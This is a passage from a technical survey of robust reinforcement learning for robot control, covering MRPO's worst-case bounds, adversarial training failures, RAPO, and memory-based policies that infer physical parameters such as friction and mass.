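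Jiang and colleagues derived MRPO from a bound on the gap between the average and the worst-case return. Let p_w be the environment where the current policy π has its lowest return, and let π̃ be the policy after the next update. Their first theorem states that

η(π̃|p_w) ≥ E[η(π̃|p)] − 2Rγ E[ϵ(p_w‖p)] / (1 − γ)² − 4R d(π, π̃) / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest absolute reward, and the expectations are over environments p drawn from any training distribution P. The quantity ϵ(p_w‖p) measures how differently p_w and p respond to the same action. It is based on the total variation distance between their next-state distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This distance is averaged over the states that π visits in p_w at each time step, and ϵ(p_w‖p) is the largest of these averages. d(π, π̃) measures the difference between the old and new policies'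 actions in the same way.

The model-distance penalty comes from bounding how much one policy's return can differ between two environments. At each step, the policy's runs in the two environments split with probability at most ϵ, so they have split by step t with probability at most tϵ. Once they split, their rewards differ by at most 2R per step. The difference in return is therefore at most the sum over t of γᵗ · tϵ · 2R, which equals 2Rγϵ/(1 − γ)². The policy-step penalty comes from the same argument, applied to two policies that sometimes choose different actions. It is counted twice because ϵ is measured along the old policy's path, while both returns being compared are the new policy's.

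If both penalties are small, raising the average must also raise the return in p_w. MRPO therefore chooses which environments to train on, then makes a small change to the policy. In practice, each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw 100 environments uniformly from the parameter range and run one episode in each. The return of that episode is the estimate η̂(π|p).
2. Take the environment with the lowest estimate as p_w.
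3. Give each environment the score η̂(π|p) − κ‖p − p_w‖. The second term stands in for the model-distance penalty, and κ is a number that the engineer tunes.
4. Keep the episodes from every environment that scores at least as high as p_w. The score of p_w is simply its return, because its distance to itself is zero.
5. Update the policy on the kept episodes with PPO, which, like TRPO, keeps each policy change small.

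### One selection round

The following invented round has four environments and κ = 400, with friction and density rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, density would be in the hundreds and friction around 1, so the distance would depend almost entirely on density.

| Environment | Friction | Density | Return | Distance to p_w | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (p_w) | 0 | 0.2 | 600 | 0 | 600 | Yes |
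| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 650 | 0.1 | 610 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 700 | 1.0 | 300 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.6 | 1,260 | Yes |

MRPO uses PPO to train the policy on environments 1, 2 and 4, while EPOpt with α = 0.5 would train on 1 and 2. MRPO drops environment 3, where the policy does almost as badly as in the worst one, and keeps environment 4, where it does well.

Under this rule, an environment stays if its return exceeds the worst return by at least κ per unit of distance. The excess per unit is 100 for environment 3, 500 for environment 2 and 1,500 for environment 4. With κ = 0, all four environments stay and MRPO becomes plain domain randomisation with PPO. As κ rises, environment 3 drops out first, then 2, then 4, until only the worst is left. Jiang and colleagues describe a larger κ as putting more emphasis on poorly performing environments. This is true of the worst environment,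 p_w, which makes up a growing share of the batch, but other poorly performing environments may be dropped first.

They also found in their experiments that as more parameters varied, the environments with poor returns lay further apart, and a single p_w no longer represented them. They therefore compared each environment with the worst ten of the 100 and kept it only if its score was at least as high as all ten of theirs.

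Of four fixed values of κ tested on the Hopper, the smallest (κ = 5) gave the highest average return and the largest (κ = 60) gave the highest worst-10% return. Raising κ gradually during training did best on both measures. MRPO had a higher worst-10% return than domain randomisation on each of six tasks.

### Does the worst case improve at every step?

Jiang and colleagues' second theorem states that MRPO's worst-case return never falls from one iteration to the next. The theorem assumes that successive policies have similar worst-case returns, which Jiang and colleagues justify on the grounds that each policy update is small.

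That assumption is too weak for the conclusion. The first theorem concerns p_w, the worst environment for the old policy, but a different environment may be the worst for the new one. Suppose the update in the example changes the four returns from 600, 650, 700 and 1,500 to 640, 690, 580 and 1,550. The return in environment 1 rises by 40, as intended, but the worst-case return falls from 600 to 580 because environment 3, which the policy did not train on, is now the worst. The two worst-case returns are still similar. A small update limits how much the worst-case return can change in one iteration, but the return can still rise or fall. Ruling out a fall requires assuming that no other environment gets much worse, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

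The penalties are also large. With γ = 0.99, the model-distance penalty is 19,800 × R × ϵ, but two returns can differ by at most 200R, so the bound rules nothing out once ϵ exceeds about 0.01.

In a deterministic simulator, the distance between two next-state distributions is 1 whenever the next states differ, however slightly. This also undermines the Lipschitz assumption that Jiang and colleagues use to replace ϵ with the distance between parameters. That assumption requires each transition probability to change by at most a constant times the change in p. Without noise, a tiny change in a parameter such as mass moves all the probability from one next state to another, so no such constant exists.

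Using the full penalty would also defeat the selection rule, which would then keep only p_w and any environments that tie with it exactly. For an unchanged policy and a distribution P that contains only one environment p, the first theorem implies that η(π|p_w), which is the score of p_w, is at least η(π|p) minus the full penalty, which is the score of p. No environment can therefore score higher than p_w.

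Jiang and colleagues report that the recommended coefficient would leave very few episodes to train on, so they tune κ instead. But whenever the tuned rule keeps an environment with a higher return than p_w, its penalty is no larger than the theorem's, and usually smaller. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the true p_w in the whole range and knows every return exactly, while the practical version has 100 draws with one episode each. The case for MRPO therefore depends on its experiments.

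### How adversarial training fails

Training two opponents in turn can drive them away from the solution. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate this with the function y² − x² + cxy, where one player picks x to maximise it and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player fully optimises against the other's last choice, x becomes cy/2 and y becomes −cx/2. With c = 3 and y = 1 at the start, x becomes 1.5, then y becomes −2.25, x about −3.4 and y about 5.1, and their magnitudes keep growing. If both players instead take small steps at the same time, as in M2TD3, x and y spiral in towards zero.

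RARL is less extreme than this example because neither player trains until it is optimal. Still, both *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) and *UACER* (2025) cite a proof that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest control problems. In experiments in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), RARL frequently became unstable during training. Its final policy did well under the original dynamics but lost control in several tasks when an adversary disturbed the system. Policies that were mathematically guaranteed to be stable stayed under control.

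An adversary can also be too strong for the policy it is training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the states that a two-legged walker visited while training against a RARL-style adversary. In many of them, the walker's torso was low and tilted and it had almost no forward speed. A robot in such a state has already fallen or is about to, so it learns little about walking. The paper's method, RACER, lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is close to falling, which reduces the incentive to push it then.

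Even when training looks successful, the policy may have learned to beat only one opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south.

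They tested for this by training ten policies, each with its own adversary, and then swapping the adversaries. The policies did well against their own adversaries and very badly against the others. Policies trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, still did well after the swap.

The Hopper showed the same pattern when its mass and friction changed. The figures below are average returns, so they do not show the worst case. The test environments combine high friction on some parts of the robot with low friction on others.

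| Hopper training | Range used to tune the methods | Separate test environments |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,662 | 1,636 |

Domain randomisation trained directly on the tuning range, which gave it an advantage in the first column. But on the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it averaged 3,864 over that range, compared with 5,659 for ordinary training and 6,323 for training with five adversaries. The randomised policy had specialised in low friction and performed worse over the rest of the range.

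In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) found a similar weakness in two-player games. Training against one adversary protected a policy from that adversary but left it vulnerable to new ones. New adversaries took longer to beat policies trained against a larger population of opponents.

EPOpt and MRPO can't overfit to a trained adversary because they have none, but they learn only from the environments they happen to draw. If a policy fails in 1 per cent of the parameter range, 100 uniform draws all miss that region with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 240 draws, the probability is 9 per cent. Later iterations draw again, but most batches will contain only one or two examples of the failure. Each additional uncertain parameter makes a small region harder to find. M2TD3 needs fewer draws because it searches along the slope of the critic,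 but it can find only failures that the critic has learned to predict.

### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization and other recent methods

By 2026, EPOpt and RARL served mainly as baselines. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses RARL's tests, which change mass and friction, to evaluate a method that adds robustness after training, while the agent plans its actions. Other recent work builds robustness into newer learning algorithms. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds it to SAC and reports an average reward more than 40 per cent higher than ordinary SAC's on a pendulum with a large change in mass. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports returns at least as high as its baselines' under most changes of physical parameters, with no drop in returns in the training environment.

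*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, April 2026) combines ideas from robust MPO and EPOpt. Its method, RAPO, replaces robust MPO's minimum over next states and EPOpt's cut-off between environments with gradual weights.

For next states, the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance δ of the simulator's own, the nominal distribution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that allows a next state the simulator rules out. The lowest expected value over this set equals

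max over λ > 0 of −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λV(s′))] − δ/λ,

where the expectation is under the nominal distribution. A search over infinitely many distributions thus becomes a search for one number, λ. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(−λV(s′)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the walking-robot example from the robust backup, the next state is worth 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it falls. With a nominal fall probability of 0.1, the expected value is 9. Setting λ = 0.1 raises the fall probability to 0.23 and lowers the expected value to 7.7. The resulting distribution is the worst one within a divergence of δ = 0.073 from the nominal distribution. A hard minimum over the two next states would treat the fall as certain. Solving for λ at every step would be slow, so RAPO trains a network to predict it from the state and action.

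RAPO also trains on a collection of simulators with different parameters and weights each one by exp(−β × score), where the score estimates how well the policy does in that simulator. With β = 0.005 and the original returns from the MRPO example as scores, the four environments would get weights of 42, 32, 25 and less than 1 per cent. Environment 3, which MRPO dropped, would get a quarter of the weight. RAPO chooses β so that the weights stay within a set KL divergence of the original weights.

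Kim and Sreenath argue that methods that search a finite set of environments miss the environments in between, and that the formula above avoids this problem, but it does so only partly. A deterministic simulator produces one next state, and every other distribution is infinitely far from it, so the alternatives must come from the other simulators in the collection. RAPO can reweight the next states they produce but cannot add new ones. Kim and Sreenath do show that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of simulators K grows.

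In the main RAPO experiment, policies learned to control a simulated two-legged walker whose mass, inertia, friction and motor torque varied between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values. The test varied one of these at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. RAPO's returns were close to ordinary PPO's inside the training range and stayed high outside it, where PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomisation's declined and RARL's were unstable. Removing either kind of weighting made RAPO less robust outside the training range.

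In a second experiment, a quadrotor had to move a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to half a metre long. The harder test doubled both limits and the strength of the random disturbances.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
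| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better. Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12 and 16 per cent. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The harder test uses a single payload and cable length, so it does not search for the worst case. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO. The baselines did not include MRPO or M2TD3.

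A stricter test is to freeze each trained policy and train a new adversary against it. Wu and colleagues did this for RACER, RARL and three of RARL's successors on four tasks, with five random seeds each. RARL, the 2017 method, was still competitive with most of the newer ones. RACER had the highest mean score on every task, but on the Hopper it scored 190 to RARL's 153, with standard deviations above 100. On the walker, RACER scored 300 and RARL 258, while QARL, a 2023 successor that gradually strengthens an initially weak adversary, scored 254. The other two successors scored below RARL on all four tasks.

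## The case for letting the policy infer its environment from experience

Advocates of history-dependent policies think memoryless ones, such as those trained by M2TD3 or RAPO, ignore useful evidence about the environment. A robot that has taken three steps has three measurements of how its feet respond to a push. If those measurements are usually enough to tell a rough floor from a slippery one, the robot can soon act almost as well as an oracle policy, and the engineer no longer has to trade speed on one floor against safety on the other.

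### The compromise a memoryless policy has to make

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) formalises the complaint. If some environments call for incompatible actions in the same state, any policy that depends only on the state loses at least a fixed fraction of the best possible return in one of them. The system with a = 1.1 or −1.1, where no memoryless linear controller works for both values, is an extreme case. Small changes in mass or friction alter the dynamics smoothly, so a compromise policy may lose much less return. The theorem doesn't apply to recurrent networks or transformers that take the history as input.

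The compromise can be easy to see in legged robots. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a policy trained over a wide range of conditions made the robot walk on its knees in a deep crouch. The low centre of mass kept the robot stable across the whole range, but it crouched even in conditions where it could have walked upright.

### The belief and its update

What a policy can know about a hidden parameter p is summarised by its belief b, a probability distribution over p given the history so far. Before the first step, b is the distribution P from which the simulator draws environments. After the policy takes action a in state s and reaches s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

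b′(p) = b(p) T(s′|s, a, p) / Σ b(q) T(s′|s, a, q),

where the sum runs over all possible values q of the parameter. Each value gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the step.

Suppose the Hopper's floor has friction 0.5 or 1.1, with equal probability. After a gentle push, the foot slides by more than a centimetre with probability 0.9 on the slippery floor and 0.3 on the rough one. If it slides, the probability that the floor is slippery rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. A second slide raises it to 0.9 and a third to 0.96. If the foot doesn't slide on the first push, the probability falls to 0.125.

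The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Each slide multiplies the odds that the floor is slippery by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each push without a slide divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the robot tracks the logarithm of the odds, it only has to add log 3 after a slide and subtract log 7 after a push without one.

A gentle push now earns 4 on either floor, while a hard push earns 10 on the rough floor and −20 on the slippery one, where it makes the robot fall. The episode has two pushes, both from the same pose.

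| Policy | Rough floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push gently (best memoryless policy) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Push gently, then hard if the foot did not slide | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Oracle | 20 | 8 | 14 |

The second policy acts on its belief. With a 0.125 probability of a slippery floor, a hard push is worth 6.25 on average, more than a gentle one. This policy has the highest average return under P of any that must infer the friction, but acting on the belief can lower the worst case. On the slippery floor, it does worse than the memoryless policy, because one time in ten the foot doesn't slide and the robot wrongly infers that the floor is probably not slippery.

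### Why the best average-return policy acts on the belief

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general argument. Predicting what happens next requires the belief b as well as the state s. Given the pair (s, b) and an action, the probability of each next state is the average of T(s′|s, a, p) over the belief, and Bayes' rule then gives the next belief. The pairs therefore form an MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. By the theorem that a single MDP needs no memory, some policy that depends only on the current pair is optimal. The expected return in this MDP is exactly the average return under P.

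An optimal policy of this kind also gathers information only as far as this raises its expected return in the time remaining. Suppose that pushes revealed nothing, but the robot could stamp its foot, which earns nothing and reveals the friction for certain. With two steps left, stamping and then choosing the right push gives 7 on average, less than the 8 from two gentle pushes. With three steps left, stamping first gives 14 on average, more than the 12 from three gentle pushes.

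Computing this policy directly is infeasible for most robots. Zintgraf and colleagues list the obstacles: the designer often doesn't know how to parameterise the true dynamics, the sum in Bayes' rule may be intractable, and planning over all pairs of state and belief is usually intractable even with the correct belief. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the policy draws one environment from its belief, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This can waste a lot of time. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the Bayes-optimal policy searched the cells systematically and matched the oracle from the second episode, while posterior sampling kept revisiting cells and took six episodes.

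### Learning the update from return alone

A recurrent policy can avoid these computations. Its network keeps a hidden state h and updates it at each step from the old h, the last action and the new observation, just as the belief is updated from the old belief and the same two inputs. If the network is large enough, h can therefore hold all the information the policy would get from the belief, without explicitly storing probabilities.

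The network needs no extra training objective to learn this, because domain randomisation already maximises average return under P, and acting on the belief gives the highest average return. In the two-push example, a recurrent policy earns more reward by pushing hard only after a firm foothold than by pushing hard at random. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm therefore strengthens that behaviour, along with the memory of whether the foot slid, without using any friction labels. Ni and colleagues call this implicit task inference. In explicit task inference, a separate model estimates the hidden parameter or some representation of it.

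In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built an early deep-learning version. At each step, their recurrent network receives the state, the previous action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its hidden state across several episodes in the same environment and resets it when the environment changes. The objective is the total reward across these episodes, so a poor first episode is worthwhile if it leads to enough extra reward later. The name refers to two kinds of learning: a standard algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over many environments, and the hidden state adapts quickly within each one.

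Duan and colleagues tested how close RL² comes to the Bayes-optimal policy on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The classical benchmark is the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 on average and the Gittins method 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins method 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins choices, it matched them. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one it had learned, and the weak point was the reinforcement learning. The theory guarantees only that a good history-dependent policy exists, so training may still fail to find it.

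### What a trained memory contains

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tests whether policies infer environment parameters that they were never trained to estimate. The policies control a humanlike robot hand, and each has an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. OpenAI's robotics team trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from the LSTM's state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The probes' accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode and rose to more than 80 per cent. With eight size categories instead of two, the LSTM's state gained about 0.9 of the 3 bits needed to identify the category with certainty in under five seconds, then levelled off.

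The policies did not store every parameter equally well. Probes for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60 per cent accuracy. They did better on a policy that rotated a plain block than on the Rubik's cube policy, which the team attributes to the block policy tossing its object around, so that weight mattered more. Training on return should produce this pattern, because storing information raises return only if it changes the policy's actions.

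A probe shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it, so the team also tested what happened when they wiped the LSTM's state. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 4 seconds to flip the cube once it had settled in, about 1.6 seconds less than on the first flip. When the team wiped the state after the tenth flip, leaving the physics unchanged, the next flip was much slower before the policy recovered. This is good evidence that the memory matters, though the wipe also erased anything else the LSTM was tracking, such as the cube's recent motion.

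When the team changed the physics mid-trial but left the policy's memory intact, failures rose more than they had after the memory was wiped, presumably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old physics before it adjusted. When a joint of the hand broke mid-trial, the policy also improved again, but it never performed quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

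### Estimating the parameter explicitly

The older approach uses a separate estimator. *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) trains a "universal" policy that receives the true parameters as an input during training. A second network learns, by supervised learning, to predict those parameters from the last few states and actions. On the robot, the policy receives this network's predictions instead of the true values, a method called online system identification.

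The method requires a simulator that reports its parameters and an engineer who knows which ones matter, because a parameter the engineer leaves out can still affect the robot. For an arm that pushes boxes, *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* varied the box's mass and two friction coefficients. A further experiment used unevenly filled boxes and had to add the centre of mass to these parameters.

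A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. If friction is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.1, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8. Neither floor in the example has that friction, and a policy that relies on the estimate may push too hard. Unexpectedly, deleting training data at random may improve the estimator. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) reports that doing so made such adaptive policies better and let one network outperform a wider one with five times as many parameters.

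VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does not need the true environment parameters. A recurrent encoder turns the history into a mean and a spread for a short vector m, which represents the unknown environment. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, past and future. The encoder's training objective favours accurate predictions and penalises large jumps in the distribution of m from one step to the next. The policy receives the mean and the spread, so it can act differently when the estimate is uncertain. On the grid with the hidden goal, variBAD matched the oracle from the third episode. Its weakness is the opposite of RL²'s, because the encoder learns whatever helps to predict states, whether or not it affects the return, and may miss a small effect on the next state that decides whether the robot falls.

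PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), also infers a vector for the environment, but the policy receives one random draw from the inferred distribution. It therefore explores by posterior sampling and shares that method's inefficiency. PEARL also learns from stored transitions that older policies collected, which may differ from those the current policy will produce when it has to identify a new environment. Sampling only recently collected transitions for the inference network was enough to maintain performance.

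*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) goes back to using true parameters. It builds on DreamerV2, which learns a recurrent model of the environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated in that model. It adds an LSTM that estimates the hidden parameters and feeds the estimates to the model, the actor (the policy network) and the critic. In the plotted episodes, the estimate came within 5 per cent of the true value after a few steps. Versions without the separate LSTM needed more than 500 steps in one task or settled on wrong values.

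Byrd and colleagues report that PrivilegedDreamer earns an average reward 41 per cent higher than the best competing method, over five tasks and three random seeds. Much of this lead comes from two tasks in which the hidden parameter also changes the goal. In one, an arm has to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. On the three tasks where only the physics varies, PrivilegedDreamer averages 706 and SAC without memory 625, a lead of 13 per cent. SAC scores higher, 946 to 789, when the robot has to throw a ball of unknown mass. Byrd and colleagues suspect this is because the policy has only a few steps to judge the ball's mass, and because the learned model's errors build up along the ball's flight.

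| Method | What training needs besides rewards | What the policy receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² and other recurrent policies | Nothing | Its own memory | Training doesn't find a useful memory |
| Online system identification | True parameters | One estimate of them | A parameter is missing from the list, or the estimate hides doubt |
| VariBAD | A model that predicts states and rewards | Mean and spread of a learned vector | The vector describes the wrong features |
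| PEARL | An inference network and recent stored data | One random draw of a learned vector | The policy acts on a wrong guess |
| PrivilegedDreamer | True parameters and a model of the environment | Estimates and the model's state | The model's errors accumulate |

Byrd and colleagues hold that a network captures hidden parameters poorly unless something forces it to estimate them. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) argued the opposite in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. To estimate parameters, a designer must assume that a particular list of them describes the system, and that list may not fit the real world. A recurrent policy can instead form its own summary of the system. As a compromise, they gave the true parameters to the critic but not to the policy, as in M2TD3. The comparison in *PrivilegedDreamer* doesn't resolve this disagreement, because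 its baselines don't include a recurrent policy trained without a model of the environment.

### The recurrent actor-critic recipe

For years such recurrent policies had a poor reputation, and papers on specialised methods often used them as a baseline to beat. Ni and colleagues suspected that the implementations were at fault. They compared the design choices in 18 earlier implementations, found that almost no two were the same, and tested the main choices on 21 tasks with four random seeds each. Their recipe for training recurrent policies has four parts.

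1. **Separate memories.** The actor and the critic each have their own recurrent network. In two simple tasks, a version with one shared network failed to learn. The critic's error produced much larger gradients than the actor's objective and probably drowned it out.
2. **Off-policy learning.** The base algorithm is TD3 or SAC, which reuse stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. Most earlier recurrent baselines used algorithms such as PPO that discard it.
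3. **A medium context length.** Training uses stretches of 64 consecutive steps in most benchmarks.
4. **Inputs that reveal what is hidden.** Besides the current observation, the networks may receive past actions and rewards, depending on the task.

The actor and critic also receive the current observation through a direct path around the memory, so the memory doesn't have to preserve it.

Ni and colleagues then changed one choice at a time. The results below come from the tasks where the change made the largest difference, so a choice usually matters less than they suggest. In the "P" tasks the robot cannot sense its velocities, and in the "V" task it cannot sense its positions.

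| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the inputs | Walker-P | 982 | 1,345 |
| TD3 to SAC | Ant-P | 311 | 2,124 |
| LSTM to GRU (a simpler recurrent network) | Walker, hidden density and friction (worst-10% return) | 766 | 931 |
| Context from 64 to 400 steps | Cheetah with hidden target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| Context from 64 to 5 steps | Hopper, physics outside the training range (success rate) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
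| Context from 64 to 5 steps | Walker-V | 121 | 264 |

In the last two rows, a network trained on only five steps at a time did better. Five steps may be enough to reveal the physics, and short sequences are easier to train on. A network with a long memory may also learn patterns specific to the training range, which would hurt the Hopper's performance outside it. Ni and colleagues conclude that the best sequence length depends on the task and needs tuning.

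Also surprisingly, the best variant in the tasks with hidden density and friction received only observations, without past actions. TD3's policy is deterministic, so apart from exploration noise, the past observations already determine the past actions. The policy may therefore be able to judge how the robot responded to its actions without receiving them as input.

The recipe is slow, taking 7 hours for a million simulated steps on the Cheetah, compared with 0.4 hours for the memoryless MRPO. However, Ni and colleagues also report that the recipe achieved better worst-10% returns than MRPO.

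### When the current state already contains the evidence

Memory is useful only if the history contains information that the current observation lacks. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how much the history adds. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid while a hidden wind pushes it towards one wall. In the open, the agent drifts downwind, so its position hints at the wind's direction. Once it reaches the wall, the wind has little further effect on it. In both places, knowing the wind's direction would hardly improve a prediction of the next step.

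"Predictive headroom" is the remaining value of knowing the parameter, measured as the improvement in the log-probability of the next state. In the wind task, the headroom would be 0.87 if the agent were equally likely to be anywhere, whatever the wind, but it was 0.08 in the states the agent actually visited. Moving the agent to a random position every second step, with the wind unchanged, raised it to 0.72. A task in which a moving point was pulled towards one of four hidden corners showed the same effect, because the point's position and velocity revealed the corner.

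A memoryless policy can therefore have more information about the hidden parameter than is assumed in the argument for memory. If it scores nearly as well as a recurrent policy, the parameter may hardly matter, or the state may already reveal it. Smirnov and colleagues measured only next-step predictions under random actions, and a trained policy would visit other states. The room for improvement in those predictions is also a poor guide to how much return is at stake, since a little information about friction may raise return considerably if it prevents a fall.

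### The same randomisation with and without memory

Peng and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck across a table to a target. They randomised 95 quantities, including the puck's mass and friction and the mass of each part of the robot arm. The policies they compared differed only in their networks. In the table below, "short history" means a memoryless network that also receives the last eight states and actions, which cover about a third of a second.

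| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Short history | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomisation made the largest difference. Adding the LSTM seems to have helped further, but there were so few trials that the 22-point gap between the LSTM and the memoryless policy on the real arm is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The LSTM's success rate held up, at 0.91, when the experimenters stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck.

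A larger gap appears in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's earlier work with the robot hand. The task was to rotate a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. Trained with every randomisation, the LSTM policy achieved a median of 13 rotations across ten trials on the real hand. A memoryless policy achieved 3.5 when its critic had an LSTM and 3 when it did not.

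However, the OpenAI team ran these three policies at different times, and hardware changes between runs can affect results as much as the differences between policies. When the team retested the same LSTM policy for the 2019 work, on a hand and setup that had since changed, its median fell from 13 to 2. The physical comparison alone therefore can't show that memory made the difference.

The simulated results are more convincing, although each curve comes from a single training run. The memoryless and LSTM policies learned the task equally fast and well without randomisation, but the LSTM policy did better with it. So the memoryless network could do the task in one environment but lacked a way to cope with many. Part of the LSTM's advantage may come from filtering out sensor noise, since both the hand and the puck experiments added noise to the observations as well as varying the physics.

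A policy with memory also seems to benefit from much wider training ranges. In its 2019 work, the OpenAI team introduced automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single calibrated environment and widens a parameter's range whenever the policy does well at its edge. For the block task, the team trained two LSTM policies for the same time, changing only the distribution of environments. The policy trained on hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 rotations on the real hand, and the one trained on automatic ranges averaged 13.3. Probes also predicted the cube's size more accurately from policies trained on wider ranges, with accuracy rising from 68 to 83 per cent, although those policies had also trained for longer. The team did not train a memoryless policy on the same wide ranges, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on memory.

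Training such a policy takes a lot of experience. In the 2018 work, learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated time without randomisation and about 100 years with it. The Rubik's cube policies used roughly 13,000 years. The best of them completed a full scramble of the cube, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten trials.

### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

The argument for memory applies to transformers as well as recurrent policies. A transformer can condition on the last few hundred steps, and adapting this way without changing its weights is called in-context adaptation. Recurrent policies remain common, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes them as the default for tasks in which a hidden parameter stays fixed.

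Another approach uses a transformer already trained for other purposes. In *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), the transformer receives a few examples of how changes to a policy's parameters affected its performance, then proposes the next change. The tasks vary in friction or mass, and the transformer needs no further training. But the method adapts between attempts rather than during them, so the robot has to get through its first attempts without serious damage.

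*RoboAda* (2026) adds inference to large robot policies that were trained without it. It keeps the policy's weights frozen, maintains a belief about how the robot's body differs from normal, and adapts the robot's behaviour accordingly. When the physics shifted in ways the policies could not observe, the average success of five policies rose from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent, over 4,400 paired episodes for each policy. When nothing had changed, success stayed within 4 percentage points of the original policy's.

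The improvement is smaller for random disturbances that average out to zero, as expected, since they leave no constant offset to infer. It also shrinks when the task becomes physically hard. With objects at 100 times their normal mass, RoboAda raised one policy's success rate from 58.0 to 76.5 per cent, but at 200 times, it raised the rate only from 36.8 to 45.0 per cent.

Other recent methods update the weights on the robot itself. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) corrects a simulator with data from the flying robot and retrains the policy in it for about five seconds. After two updates and ten seconds of flight, the policy had compensated for a large error in the original simulator. This approach can handle disturbances that nobody thought to randomise, but a robot could fall before the policy adapts.

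For a new policy, the strongest form of the approach is now a history-dependent network trained over a wide range of environments, with the simulator's true parameters given to the critic or an estimator during training. For a large existing policy, RoboAda's results suggest that adding a belief at deployment is more promising. Neither method removes the drawbacks of a very wide range. *Beyond Domain Randomization* also tested rapid motor adaptation, a widely used form of explicit inference for legged robots, in which a network learns to infer from recent history the information given to a fully informed policy. The resulting policy was still overly cautious over the wide range.

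## Whether the two approaches are rivals in principle

A policy that infers which environment it is in can also be trained for the worst case, because worst-case training specifies an objective and task inference specifies a class of policies. The two approaches still differ on how likely each environment is before the first step, and on how much a policy should risk to find out which one it is in. A small invented problem shows where they agree and where they differ.

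### Ten choices in an unknown environment

An episode has ten steps with no discounting, and the policy takes one of three actions at each step. The environment is either 1 or 2, and the policy does not observe which.

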